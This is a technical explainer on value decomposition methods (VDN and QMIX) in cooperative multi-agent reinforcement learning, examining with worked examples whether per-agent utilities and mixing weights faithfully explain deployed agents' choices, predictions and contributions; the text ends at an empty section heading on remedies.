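# Do value decompositions in multi-agent reinforcement learning faithfully explain how deployed agents behave?

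## What is a value decomposition, and which parts of it run at deployment?

A value decomposition is a way of training a team of artificial agents that share one reward. Each agent has a neural network that assigns a number to every action it can take, and a further network or formula combines those numbers into a single estimate of how well the whole team will do. Training adjusts these parts together until the combined estimate fits the rewards the team collected. After training, the agents usually run without the combining network or formula, and each chooses its actions using only its own numbers. The two best-known methods are value decomposition networks (VDN), which add the agents' numbers, and QMIX, which combines them with a small network.

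Those numbers can be used to explain what an agent did, but the explanations may be wrong. Suppose a warehouse robot turns left, and its network had assigned 3 to turning left and 1 to going straight on. An engineer could cite the 3 to explain the turn. The engineer could also treat the weights that combined the robots' numbers in training as a record of which robot mattered most to the team. Whether either reading is right depends partly on which parts of the trained system were still running when the robot turned.

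### One reward, many partial views

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Through trial and error, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The standard model for a cooperating team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) defines it as a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and everyone's actions, one reward function for the whole team, a set of observations for each agent with their probabilities, and either a fixed number of steps or a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

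At each step, all the agents act at the same time, and their actions form a joint action. The state is the full situation, which in general no agent can access. Agent *i* has a history, the record of its own observations and actions so far. Its policy is the rule that turns this history into an action.

*QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) gives a concrete example of the model, using small battles in the computer game StarCraft II with one agent per soldier. Each agent receives the distance and relative position of the units within a circle of radius 9, and it cannot tell a dead unit from one that is out of range. The state, which is available only to the training procedure, covers the whole map and includes every unit's health, its shields and the time until it can fire again. All agents receive the same reward, which does not record which soldier did the damage. It consists of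 the damage dealt to the enemy, 10 points for each kill and 200 for wiping out the other side, scaled so that a team can earn at most 20 in one battle.

The quantity that value-based methods try to learn is the Q-value. For a team, it is the discounted reward to expect if the agents take the joint action **a** after the joint history **h** and then follow their policies:

$$Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid \mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}\right]$$

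Q-learning estimates such values from experience. After each step, it compares the old estimate with the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The difference is the temporal-difference error, and the method adjusts the old estimate slightly to reduce it. An agent with good Q-values can simply take the action with the highest Q-value, which is called the greedy action.

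A team could in principle do the same with one Q-value per joint action, but there would be too many joint actions. In an eight-against-eight battle, each soldier has 14 actions (four moves, eight possible targets, stopping and doing nothing), which makes about 1.5 billion joint actions at every step. Choosing one would also require access to all eight soldiers' histories at once. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) found that fully central learning can fail even in two-player tasks. One agent learns something useful, the second agent's exploration interferes and lowers the team's reward, and training settles on one active agent and one "lazy" one.

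The opposite approach is to let each agent run Q-learning independently on the team reward. Each agent's environment then includes teammates whose behavior is also changing, so the same action can lead to a high reward at one point in training and a low one later, for reasons the agent cannot observe. Independent Q-learning often works tolerably, but it is not guaranteed to converge.

Value decomposition uses centralised training with decentralised execution, an approach between full centralisation and full decentralisation. Training may use any information, including the state and all agents' histories, but each trained agent acts only on its own history. Amato calls this the most common arrangement in the field and says that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined it. He considers learning centralised if it uses any information or coordination that the agents will lack when they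 act.

### From a sum to a mixing network

VDN assumes that the joint value is roughly a sum of per-agent utilities:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

Each utility Q_i comes from a recurrent network, which carries memory between steps and so can summarise a history. Sunehag and colleagues used networks with layers of only 32 units in two-player mazes where each agent saw a five-by-five patch. The agents had no individual rewards. Training added up the utilities of the actions they had taken, computed the temporal-difference error of the sum, and backpropagated that error through the addition into both networks. A sum is largest when each of its terms is largest, so agents that act greedily on their own utilities choose the same joint action as a central controller maximising the sum.

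The plain sum gives every agent's utility the same weight in every situation and does not use the state, which is available during training. QMIX changes both, and its four stages run as follows at each step of a stored episode.

1. Every agent network takes in the agent's current observation and last action, updates its memory and puts out one utility per action. In the 2018 StarCraft experiments the memory was a gated recurrent unit of 64 numbers. The agents shared one set of weights, and a label for each agent in the input let them behave differently all the same.
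2. A set of hypernetworks, which are networks whose outputs serve as the weights of another network, takes in the state *s*. Their last operation is an absolute value, so none of the mixing weights they produce is negative. They produce the bias terms from the state as well, and those may have either sign.
3. The mixing network, or mixer, takes in the utilities of the actions that the agents chose and, with the weights just produced, turns them into the joint value.
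4. The training procedure compares the joint value with a target and corrects the hypernetworks and the agent networks together.

With a single hidden layer, which had 32 units in the StarCraft experiments, the mixer comes to

$$Q_{tot} = \mathbf{w}_2(s)^{\top}\,\mathrm{ELU}\big(W_1(s)\,\mathbf{q} + \mathbf{b}_1(s)\big) + b_2(s), \qquad W_1(s),\,\mathbf{w}_2(s) \ge 0$$

where **q** is the list of chosen utilities and ELU is an increasing function that acts on each hidden unit. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the longer journal version, give the reasons for two of these choices. The state enters through the hypernetworks because the joint value should be free to rise or fall with any feature of the state; fed in beside the utilities, the state would have to obey the same one-way rule as they do.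 And the more usual ReLU function, which turns every negative input into zero, would often have blocked the corrections on their way back to the agents.

The loss is the squared temporal-difference error of the joint value, summed over a batch of stored experience:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum \big(y - Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a},s)\big)^2, \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}',\mathbf{a}',s')$$

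A second copy of all the networks computes the target *y*. This copy is updated only periodically, every 200 episodes in the 2018 set-up, so that the target does not shift with every correction. That set-up kept the latest 5,000 episodes as replay data and drew 32 at a time for training. The agents gathered these episodes by mixing greedy actions with random ones, starting with only random actions and ending with one random action in twenty.

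By the chain rule, the correction that reaches agent *i*'s network is the joint error multiplied by ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i, the slope of the joint value in that agent's utility. Where the mixer gives an agent a small slope, the agent's network changes little. Rashid and colleagues compare the mixer to a manager that coordinates learning while exchanging very little with the agents, since it only takes in their utilities and sends back gradients. The mixer therefore shapes the agent networks, and its effect on them remains after it is removed. The loss compares only the joint value with the rewards and has no term that checks any single utility.

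### Why each agent can choose alone

Dropping the mixer is safe only if the agents' separate greedy choices add up to the joint action that the joint value ranks first. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named this condition Individual-Global-Max, or IGM. Utilities satisfy it for a joint value at a joint history **h** when

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}^{*}) = \max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}), \qquad \text{where } \mathbf{a}^{*} \text{ joins every agent's own greedy action } a_i^{*} = \arg\max_{a} Q_i(h_i,a)$$

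The definition applies to one joint history at a time. Ideally the condition holds at every joint history or, as Amato puts it, at least at those the policy visits.

QMIX secures IGM through monotonicity, the rule that ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent: raising one agent's utility never lowers the joint value. The non-negative weights bring this about, since the mixer only ever multiplies the utilities by numbers that are zero or more and puts the results through an increasing function. The proof that monotonicity is enough is short. Take any joint action. Replace agent 1's part in it with agent 1's highest-utility action and leave the others alone. Agent 1's utility rises or stays the same, so the joint value cannot fall. Do the same for agent 2, and so on through the team. The last joint action in this chain consists of everybody's greedy choices. The chain could have started anywhere, so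 no joint action has a higher joint value than that one. (A weight of exactly zero can produce ties, in which case the greedy combination is one of several equally good ones.)

A two-agent example shows how little information the agents need to choose their actions. Agent 1 can hold (utility 1) or advance (utility 3), and agent 2 can fire (utility 4) or retreat (utility 2). The team may be in either of two states, *s* and *s′*, which the agents cannot tell apart, so their utilities are the same in both. The mixer, which receives the state, computes 2Q₁ + 0.5Q₂ + 1 in *s* and 0.1Q₁ + 3Q₂ in *s′*.

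| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Joint value in *s* | Joint value in *s′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| hold (1) | fire (4) | 5 | 12.1 |
| hold (1) | retreat (2) | 4 | 6.1 |
| advance (3) | fire (4) | 9 | 12.3 |
| advance (3) | retreat (2) | 8 | 6.3 |

Advance and fire has the highest joint value in both columns, and each agent can find its action in that pair by comparing its own two numbers, without knowing the state or the mixer's weights. Almost everything else in the table depends on the state. If agent 1 holds when it should advance, the joint value drops by 4 in *s* and by 0.2 in *s′*. If agent 2 retreats when it should fire, it drops by 1 in *s* and by 6 in *s′*. The second-best pair also differs between the states. Deleting the mixer doesn't change how this team behaves, but it removes all of these differences between the states.

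The guarantee applies to the joint value learned in training, whether or not that value is accurate. *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026), which builds on QMIX, says that each agent's greedy local choice yields the team-optimal action. This holds for the learned joint value but can fail for the task itself, because no monotonic mixer can exactly represent a task in which one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment. Son and colleagues made this point in 2019, calling VDN's sum and QMIX's monotonicity sufficient for IGM but more restrictive than necessary.

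### What is left when training ends

Rashid and colleagues wrote in 2020 that users can discard the mixer after training. Amato also says that only training needs the mixer, and that each agent keeps its recurrent network. All of QMIX's components are listed below.

| Part | What goes into it | At deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent network, with its memory | The agent's own observations and actions | Runs |
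| Greedy choice among the permitted actions | The agent's own utilities | Runs |
| Random exploration | A schedule of probabilities | Off |
| Hypernetworks and mixing weights | The state | Gone |
| Mixer and joint value | The chosen utilities and the mixing weights | Gone |
| Target copies, replay data, loss | Stored episodes and rewards | Gone |

For VDN the list is shorter, because its mixer is a plus sign.

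"Permitted" in the second row means that the agent takes the highest-utility action among those the game allows at that moment. A StarCraft soldier, for example, can attack only an enemy within its shooting range. The highest number in the agent's output may therefore belong to an action it could not take.

The mixer did not choose actions during training either. In the algorithm that Rashid and colleagues present, each agent selects its non-random actions from its own utilities while the team gathers experience, and they list this among the method's essential features. The procedure computes the joint value later, when it replays the stored episode to calculate the loss. The joint value at a given time step therefore never caused the action taken at that step, in training or afterwards, but it influenced later actions through training updates to the agents. Someone who runs the agents in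 a simulator, where the state is available, can keep the mixer on and log the joint value beside the actions without affecting what the agents do.

All this holds for purely value-based methods. Some related actor-critic methods use a decomposed value to train separate policy networks, and these can drop the utilities at deployment as well.

### Where these methods are in use

QMIX is eight years old and still used, both in applications and as a baseline for newer methods. *Cooperative EV Charging Assignment Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to assign electric vehicles to charging stations. Six agents, one per station, act on local observations, and the mixer also receives the global state during training. *Distributed quantum architecture search using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) uses it to design quantum circuits. A survey of transport research, *Multi-Agent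 Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), lists traffic signals, robot teams and groups of exploring drones as suitable tasks.

The quality of the QMIX baseline varies between papers. *MA-JEPA* (2026) compares its own method with a tuned public implementation of QMIX. In *AssemblyGrid v1* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robots form temporary groups to make products, 84 of 90 QMIX runs delivered nothing in the final test. IPPO and MAPPO, which have no mixer, had 4 and 1 such failures in 90 runs each. In 70 of the QMIX runs, the temporal-difference loss had risen more than tenfold, and the typical size of the joint value had grown by one to two orders of magnitude. However, this bare implementation computed the target with the network being trained instead of the slowly updated copy that QMIX normally uses, so the result is better evidence about that configuration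 than about QMIX in general.

Documented runs on hardware are rarer. *JaxRobotarium* (2025) compares QMIX policies on physical robots in a laboratory test bed with the same policies in simulation. In the Arctic Transport task, the average reward was −3.5 in simulation and −3.0 on the real robots, with a success rate of 1.0 and no collisions in either. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a team of learned controllers in public use. Its 67 controllers set speed limits along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, and were trained in a traffic simulator and then deployed directly on the road. This shows that simulator-trained teams can be used in the real world, but it is not evidence about value decompositions in particular. The system also masks invalid actions and applies several safety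 guards before a limit appears on a sign, so the networks alone do not determine the posted limits.

Most studies test agents only in simulation. *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (2026) finds that most work on connected vehicles relies on simulated evaluation, and *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) finds the same for reinforcement learning in networks of physical devices, such as building controls and traffic systems. So in the research literature, "deployment" or "execution" usually means a test like the one Rashid and colleagues ran in 2018. They paused training every 100 episodes, switched exploration off, let each agent act greedily on its own utilities for 20 battles against the game's built-in opponent, and counted the wins. The training-only parts aren't used to choose actions in such a test, so it is a fair model of deployment in that respect, but the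 battles still take place in the simulator where the agents trained.

### Four things a value might explain

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge relies on it.

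They were writing about language models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) restates the distinction for current ones. It adds that researchers have to judge faithfulness through indirect measures because they cannot observe a model's decision process directly. For a QMIX agent, a faithful explanation reflects what actually produced the behaviour, and at least the last step can be observed. The network outputs a utility for each action, the agent takes the permitted action with the highest utility, and anyone can log both the utilities and the action. How the network arrived at the utilities is as obscure as in any other neural network.

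However, someone who asks for an explanation may be asking any of four questions, and the same numbers can serve as an answer to each. Here are the questions, with sentences about the two agents above in state *s*.

- Choice, or why the agent took this action: "Agent 1 advanced because its network gave advancing a 3 and holding a 1."
- Prediction, or what return to expect: "From here the team will collect about 9 more points of reward."
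- Contribution, or how much of the result is one agent's doing: "Agent 1 matters most here, since its weight is four times agent 2's."
- Motive, or what the agent was after: "Agent 1 advanced to draw fire away from its partner."

Each of these four plausible claims can be false while the others are true. The claim about choice is false if the agent would have advanced whatever the two numbers were, for instance because holding was not a permitted action. The prediction is false if teams in that position go on to collect 4 points on average. The claim about contribution is doubtful if the team would do just as well with a much worse agent in agent 1's place. The claim about motive, that agent 1 advanced to draw fire, is probably false if it also advances when its partner is out of danger.

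The four readings also depend on different parts of the system. The claim about choice uses only numbers that exist at deployment. The 9 in the prediction is a joint value, and the weights behind the claim about contribution come from the hypernetworks, so both depend on parts that are absent at deployment. The system doesn't record motives, so an observer has to infer them from utilities or actions over many situations. In the example, agent 1 advances in both *s* and *s′* for the same reason, a utility of 3 against 1, but its contribution differs because its weight is four times agent 2's in *s* and one-thirtieth of agent 2's in *s′*. Someone who has only the deployed agents cannot tell which ratio applies.

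## What do the per-agent numbers mean?

Both methods' designers denied that an agent's own Q-value forecasts the reward to expect from an action, despite its name. Rashid and colleagues wrote in 2018 that each Q_i is, strictly speaking, a utility and not a value function, because by itself it does not estimate an expected return. They repeated this in 2020, but in both papers they called the utilities value functions to keep the terminology simple. Sunehag and colleagues had already made a similar point about VDN, that its utilities need not be the action-values of any particular reward.

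That leaves open what the numbers are. For VDN there is an exact answer, though it depends on some strong assumptions.

### A formula for VDN's utilities

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, worked out which utilities minimise VDN's loss. They studied an idealised kind of training called fitted Q-iteration. It holds the target *y* fixed for every joint action, finds the utilities whose sum best fits those targets over the replay data, computes new targets from the new joint value, and repeats. Their formula describes one such round. In the simplest case, where every agent observes the full state *s*, it is

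$$Q_i(s,a_i)=\mathbb{E}\big[y(s,a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i})\big]-\frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\big[y(s,\mathbf{a})\big]+w_i(s),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i(s)=0$$

The first term is the average target when agent *i* takes action *a_i* and its teammates (**a**₋ᵢ) act as they did in the replay data. The second subtracts most of the overall average target in that state. The last, *w_i*, is an arbitrary number for each agent, except that these numbers must sum to zero across the team.

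Wang and colleagues prove the result with a matrix inverse, but in this simple case a little calculus is enough. Fix a state and let *p_j(a_j)* be the share of the data in which agent *j* takes action *a_j*. If the agents chose their actions independently, the loss is

$$\sum_{\mathbf{a}} p_1(a_1)\cdots p_n(a_n)\Big(y(\mathbf{a})-\sum_{j} Q_j(a_j)\Big)^2$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each utility is zero, which gives

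$$Q_i(a_i)=\bar{y}_i(a_i)-\sum_{j\neq i} m_j$$

where ȳ_i(a_i) is the average target when agent *i* takes *a_i*, and *m_j* is agent *j*'s average utility over the data. Now average both sides over agent *i*'s own actions. The result is *m*₁ + … + *m_n* = ȳ, the overall average target. Every agent yields this same equation, so the data fix the sum of the agents' averages but not how it divides among them. Writing agent *i*'s average as ȳ/*n* + *w_i* and substituting it back gives the formula.

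The factor (*n* − 1)/*n* makes the shares add up. If every joint action in a two-agent game earns 7, every action's average target is 7, and the formula gives each agent 7 − 3.5 = 3.5, plus its arbitrary term, although neither agent will ever receive a reward of 3.5. Wang and colleagues interpret the first two terms as an implicit assignment of credit, close to an older method called difference rewards.

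### The button game

A small game shows how much the utilities depend on the data. Two agents each have a button. The team earns 1 if at least one agent presses and 0 if neither does. The game then ends, so the target is the reward. The table compares the utilities for two sets of replay data, with both arbitrary terms set to zero.

| | Each agent presses 50% of the time | Each agent presses 90% of the time |
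|---|---|---|
| Average target for pressing | 1 | 1 |
| Average target for not pressing | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Overall average target | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Utility of pressing | 0.625 | 0.505 |
| Utility of not pressing | 0.125 | 0.405 |
| Gap between the two | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The rules and the greedy action are the same in both columns. But the gap shrinks to a fifth of its size, because an agent that doesn't press hurts the team only when its partner doesn't press either. With two agents, the gap equals the share of the data in which the partner did not press. In a team of ten that pressed at random, it would equal the chance that none of the other nine pressed, which is 1 in 512.

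So a small gap doesn't show that the action hardly matters in the game. The gap tends to shrink as the team learns. Suppose both agents have learned to press but still take a random action one time in twenty, as in the last phase of QMIX's training. Half of those random actions are presses, so each agent fails to press 2.5% of the time, and once such episodes fill the replay data, the gap is 0.025. With no exploration, the data would contain no failures to press, so the utility of not pressing could be any number.

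The gap reflects how teammates behaved in the replay data. At deployment, with exploration off, the partner always presses, so the team would lose no reward if the agent didn't press.

This dependence on the data disappears when the reward is a sum of separate parts, one for each agent. Sunehag and colleagues motivated VDN with such a case, in which one part of the team's reward depends on agent 1's observation and action and the other depends on agent 2's. In a one-step game like this, agent 2's part adds the same amount to both of agent 1's averages, so the gap between them is just the difference that agent 1's action makes to its own part. The reward in the button game can't be split this way, because once one agent presses, the other's press adds nothing.

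### A check against trained networks

The formula describes an ideal fit, but Rashid and colleagues published numbers from real networks that can be compared with it. In their two-step game, agent 1 first chooses which of two smaller games the pair will play. One gives a reward of 7 whatever the agents do. The other gives 0 if both choose action A, 1 if they choose differently and 8 if both choose B. The researchers trained VDN on this task with fully random actions, so the data were close to uniform. In the second small game, the average target is 0.5 for A and 4.5 for B, and the overall average is 2.5. With the arbitrary terms set to zero, the formula gives utilities of −0.75 for A and 3.25 for B.

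| Joint action | Reward | Joint value from the formula | Joint value that VDN learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | −1.5 | −1.87 |
| A, B | 1 | 2.5 | 2.31 |
| B, A | 1 | 2.5 | 2.33 |
| B, B | 8 | 6.5 | 6.51 |

The largest error is 0.37, which is reasonable for networks trained on a sliding window of 500 episodes. Rashid and colleagues also trained agents with independent Q-learning on the same game. Agent 1 learned 0.50 for A and 4.50 for B, and agent 2 learned 0.50 and 4.47. These values match the first term of the formula almost exactly, and they are expected returns, but only for an agent whose partner acts at random. VDN's ideal utilities for A and B also differ by 4, but both are 1.25 lower, even before the arbitrary terms are added.

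In this game the data can also change which action an agent prefers. The best joint value that VDN learned for the second small game was 6.51, which is less than the reward of 7 in the first, so agent 1's utilities at the first step favoured the first. If the replay data had instead come from agents that chose B 90% of the time in the second small game, the formula would give utilities of −2.43 for A and 3.97 for B, and a best joint value of 7.94. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, the first-step targets would then be 7.86 for the second small game and 6.93 for the first, so agent 1's preference would reverse. An explanation such as "agent 1 chose this game because its utility was higher" would be correct in both cases, but a full explanation would have to mention the data.

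### Where the assumptions fail

The formula requires the agents to have chosen their actions independently, given what each observed, and to have tried every action in every situation. Agents that explore separately meet this condition at any one moment in training, but replay data combine many moments and may not meet it. Suppose half of the data in the button game comes from an early period, when each agent pressed 10% of the time, and half from a later one, when each pressed 90% of the time. Both agents press in 41% of the pooled episodes, compared with the 25% that independent choices at the same overall rates would give, so an agent's own press is evidence that its partner pressed too. Putting the pooled averages into the formula gives utilities of 0.705 and −0.115, while the true best fit is 0.545 and 0.045.

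The other requirement is that each agent's latest observation reveals the full state. Wang and colleagues argue that StarCraft battles come close, because a living soldier can observe nearly all the others. Still, they added the state to every agent's observation in their StarCraft experiments to make the assumption true. Rashid and colleagues found that agents without memory did well on one StarCraft map. They also found that memory was crucial on another, where three soldiers must retreat while firing for most of the battle, so the latest observation is not enough on at least that map.

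Without either assumption, a formula this simple probably doesn't exist. Wang and colleagues prove that such a formula would also solve a broad class of least-squares problems for which no general formula is known. In practice, VDN also takes small gradient steps instead of solving each round exactly, and its agents often share one network. Even when each round is solved exactly, repeating the fit can make the values grow without limit on some data, which matters when reading them as predictions.

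The simple formula requires these assumptions. Without them, the best-fitting utilities still depend on the data and include a free term, so they still can't be read as expected returns.

### What training leaves undetermined

The free term is easy to underestimate. In the button game with uniform data, adding 5 to both of agent 1's utilities and subtracting 5 from both of agent 2's leaves the sum of the two agents' utilities unchanged for every joint action.

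| | Not press | Press |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, before | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Agent 1, after | 5.125 | 5.625 |
| Agent 2, before | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Agent 2, after | −4.875 | −4.375 |

Both agents still press, and the loss and all the joint values are unchanged, including the 1.25 for two presses. But someone reading the new numbers as forecasts would conclude that agent 1 will get more than 5 points, in a game where the maximum is 1, and that agent 2 is a burden on the team. Training does not favor either version, so which one it produces depends on incidental details such as the starting weights. If the two agents share one network and receive identical inputs, their utilities must be equal and the free term vanishes. This follows from the network's design, however, and adding the label that lets agents with a shared network behave differently allows the free term again.

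VDN does determine the gap in utility between two actions of the same agent. If two sets of utilities give the same sum for every joint action, then changing only agent 1's action changes that sum by agent 1's gap, so the gap must be the same in both sets. The gap is also in units of reward, because VDN adds the utilities without rescaling them.

QMIX has more freedom because its mixer can compensate for changes in scale. In the earlier example of advancing and holding, multiplying agent 1's utilities of 3 and 1 by ten and dividing its weight in each state by ten leaves every joint value unchanged. But agent 1's gap grows from 2 to 20, so neither the size of the gap nor the weight means much without the other.

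The general argument goes further. Let *g* be any strictly increasing function. Replace agent 1's utility Q₁ with *g*(Q₁), and let the mixer apply the inverse of *g* before it does anything else. The new mixer is still monotonic, and the joint values and greedy actions don't change. So a sufficiently flexible mixer determines only the order of an agent's actions. This fits what Rashid and colleagues ask of the agent networks when they describe which joint values QMIX can represent: each utility must rank the agent's actions in the same order as the joint value does, and its size doesn't matter. (Where the mixer gives an agent a weight of zero, even the order is free.)

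However, real mixers are less flexible than this argument requires. Rashid and colleagues state that a mixer with non-negative weights can approximate any monotonic function if it is wide enough, but this overstates what their own mixer can do. The slope of its ELU function never falls as the input rises, and non-negative weights preserve this property. As a result, raising one agent's utility must add at least as much to the joint value when a teammate's utility is high as when it is low. The button game has the opposite pattern, since a press adds 1 if the partner doesn't press and nothing if the partner does, so this mixer fits the game no better than VDN's sum does, whatever its width.

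The same property limits which rescalings the mixer can undo. Suppose agent 1 has three actions with utilities 1, 2 and 3, and the mixer treats them linearly. If the utilities became 1, 2.9 and 3, the mixer could compensate with a shallow slope followed by a steep one. If they became 1, 1.1 and 3, it would need a steep slope followed by a shallow one, which it can't produce. The mixer also can't undo a rescaling that depends on parts of an agent's history that the state doesn't record, because it receives only the state.

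Trained mixers may be even more constrained in practice than the method requires. When Rashid and colleagues plotted QMIX's learned mixing functions on two StarCraft maps, they were close to linear at almost every time step. If a mixer stays linear, the ratios between an agent's gaps are determined, just as the ratio between two temperature differences is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. An engineer could then say that one mistake would have been twice as bad as another by the same agent at the same moment. But the evidence for linearity comes from plots of only two maps, and the method doesn't guarantee it.

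### Which comparisons are meaningful

| Comparison | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| Two actions of one agent, at one moment | Order and gap, given the data | Order, and ratios of gaps if the mixer is linear |
| Two agents, at one moment | Gaps share a unit but assume different teammates; levels are arbitrary | Not without the mixer |
| One agent, at two moments | Gaps, given the data; levels only in part | Not without the mixer |

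The first row covers what an agent needs to act. It supports an explanation such as "agent 1 pressed because its utility for pressing was higher".

Comparisons between agents are much weaker, even for VDN. Suppose that in the replay data for the button game, agent 1 pressed half the time and agent 2 pressed 90% of the time. Agent 1's gap is then 0.1, because its partner failed to press only 10% of the time, and agent 2's gap is 0.5. The two agents have identical buttons and roles, but pressing seems to matter five times as much for agent 2 because its partner pressed less often in training.

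Whether an agent's numbers can be compared between moments depends on what the agents can observe. Suppose the room with the buttons has a light that is sometimes red and sometimes green. If both agents can see it, training could add 5 to agent 1's utilities and subtract 5 from agent 2's only when the light is red. Agent 1's numbers would then change whenever the light did, even though the game stayed the same. If only agent 1 can see the light, this can't happen, because agent 2's utilities can't cancel the change. The free term can therefore vary only with information that the agents share. The formula requires that every agent can work out the full state, and this assumption also leaves the levels most free.

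In 2017, Sunehag and colleagues plotted two agents' utilities over one game of Fetch, in which the agents collect objects for 3 points each and return them for 5 more, with all points going to the team. Each agent's utility mostly rose before its own pick-ups and returns, and they concluded that the network had split the joint value into sensible parts. The free term doesn't undermine this conclusion, because an agent with a five-by-five view often can't detect a rise in its partner's utility and so can't cancel it. But the evidence is a single plotted game, and Fetch is a favourable case because one identifiable agent earns each reward.

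For QMIX, even the gaps between a single agent's action values are hard to compare across states. In the earlier example, agent 1's gap between advancing and holding was the same in both states, but holding by mistake lowered the joint value twenty times as much in *s* as in *s′*.

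## When do the agents' separate choices miss the best joint action?

VDN and QMIX satisfy the Individual-Global-Max (IGM) condition, so the agents' separate greedy choices always maximise the learned joint value. However, these choices may not earn the team the most reward.

"Agent 1 took this action because its utility was highest" can therefore be true even when the action was not best for the team. A small game shows how this happens.

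### A game in which the best action looks worst

Son and colleagues used a one-step game with two agents, each with three actions. The team earns 8 if both agents play A, loses 12 if only one does, and earns nothing if neither does.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

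Suppose the replay data contain all nine combinations equally often. When an agent plays A, the team earns 8 a third of the time and −12 otherwise, an average of −5.33. When the agent plays B or C, the average is −4. The overall average is −4.44, so the formula for VDN's utilities gives each agent −3.11 for A and −1.78 for B and C (with the arbitrary terms set to zero). Each agent therefore avoids A, and the team earns 0 instead of 8.

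When Son and colleagues trained VDN on this game with fully random actions for 20,000 steps, agent 1 preferred C and agent 2 preferred B. The network gave A,A a joint value of −5.42, the lowest of the nine joint actions.

The outcome depends heavily on how often the partner plays A. If the partner plays A with probability *p*, switching from B to A gains 20 when the partner plays A and loses 12 when it doesn't, so the gap between the two utilities is

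$$20p-12(1-p)=32p-12$$

This is positive when *p* is above 3/8. Under random play *p* is 1/3, just below this threshold. Two agents that happened to play A 40% of the time would learn to prefer it, and their greedy choices would then add more plays of A to the replay data. Agents that start below the threshold would learn to avoid A, making it rarer in the data. A low utility for A therefore reflects how rarely the partner played A in training, and an engineer would be wrong to take it as evidence that A is a bad action.

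### What QMIX learns in the same game

QMIX can represent joint values that a sum can't, but in Son and colleagues' run it also failed to choose A,A. It learned these joint values.

| | Agent 2 plays A (−0.92) | Agent 2 plays B (0.00) | Agent 2 plays C (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A (−1.02) | −8.08 | −8.08 | −8.08 |
| Agent 1 plays B (0.11) | −8.08 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Agent 1 plays C (0.10) | −8.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

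The numbers in brackets are the agents' utilities. Both agents rank A last, so a monotonic mixer cannot give A,A a higher joint value than A,B. But the real payoff is 8 for A,A and −12 for A,B, so the closest fit gives them the same value. The five combinations that contain an A have an average payoff of (8 − 48)/5 = −8, which is very close to the value the network learned.

Son and colleagues attribute this failure to the monotonicity constraint. The constraint rules out an exact fit, but it doesn't by itself force the wrong choice, because a better monotonic fit exists that selects A,A. If both agents ranked A first, a monotonic mixer could give A,A its true value of 8 and would have to give the other eight combinations a shared value of −6. The squared errors over the nine combinations would total 288, compared with 320 for the solution in which both agents rank A last.

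Training has trouble reaching the better solution. For an agent to move A from last place to first in small steps, its utility for A must at some point equal its utility for B or C. The mixer assigns the same value to two actions with equal utilities, and the errors then add up to at least 344. This region of high error separates the two solutions, so training that reaches the worse one gets stuck there. Agents whose early averages favour B and C probably start on that side.

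In a related game, the Climb Game, QMIX sometimes finds the best joint action. Two agents again have three actions each, and the best pair earns 11, while a mismatch can earn −30. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained QMIX on this game 30 times, and a few outlying runs found the best pair. The best run learned a joint value of 11.10 for that pair, close to the true payoff. It learned −9.54 for every combination containing the second action, although the real payoffs of those five combinations range from −30 to 7 and average −9.4. Agent 1's utility for its second action was −5,154. Since the game's worst payoff is −30, that utility can't be a payoff forecast and only ranks the action last.

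The training data can make the misfit worse. Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, trained QMIX on a version of the three-action game that pays 12 for A,A, with agents that mostly acted greedily. QMIX learned a joint value of −12.0 for all five combinations containing an A, which include both the best and the worst outcomes in the game. Once the agents avoid A, they very rarely both explore it at the same time, so the average over those five combinations comes almost entirely from one agent trying A alone.

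### Remedies that keep agents' choices separate

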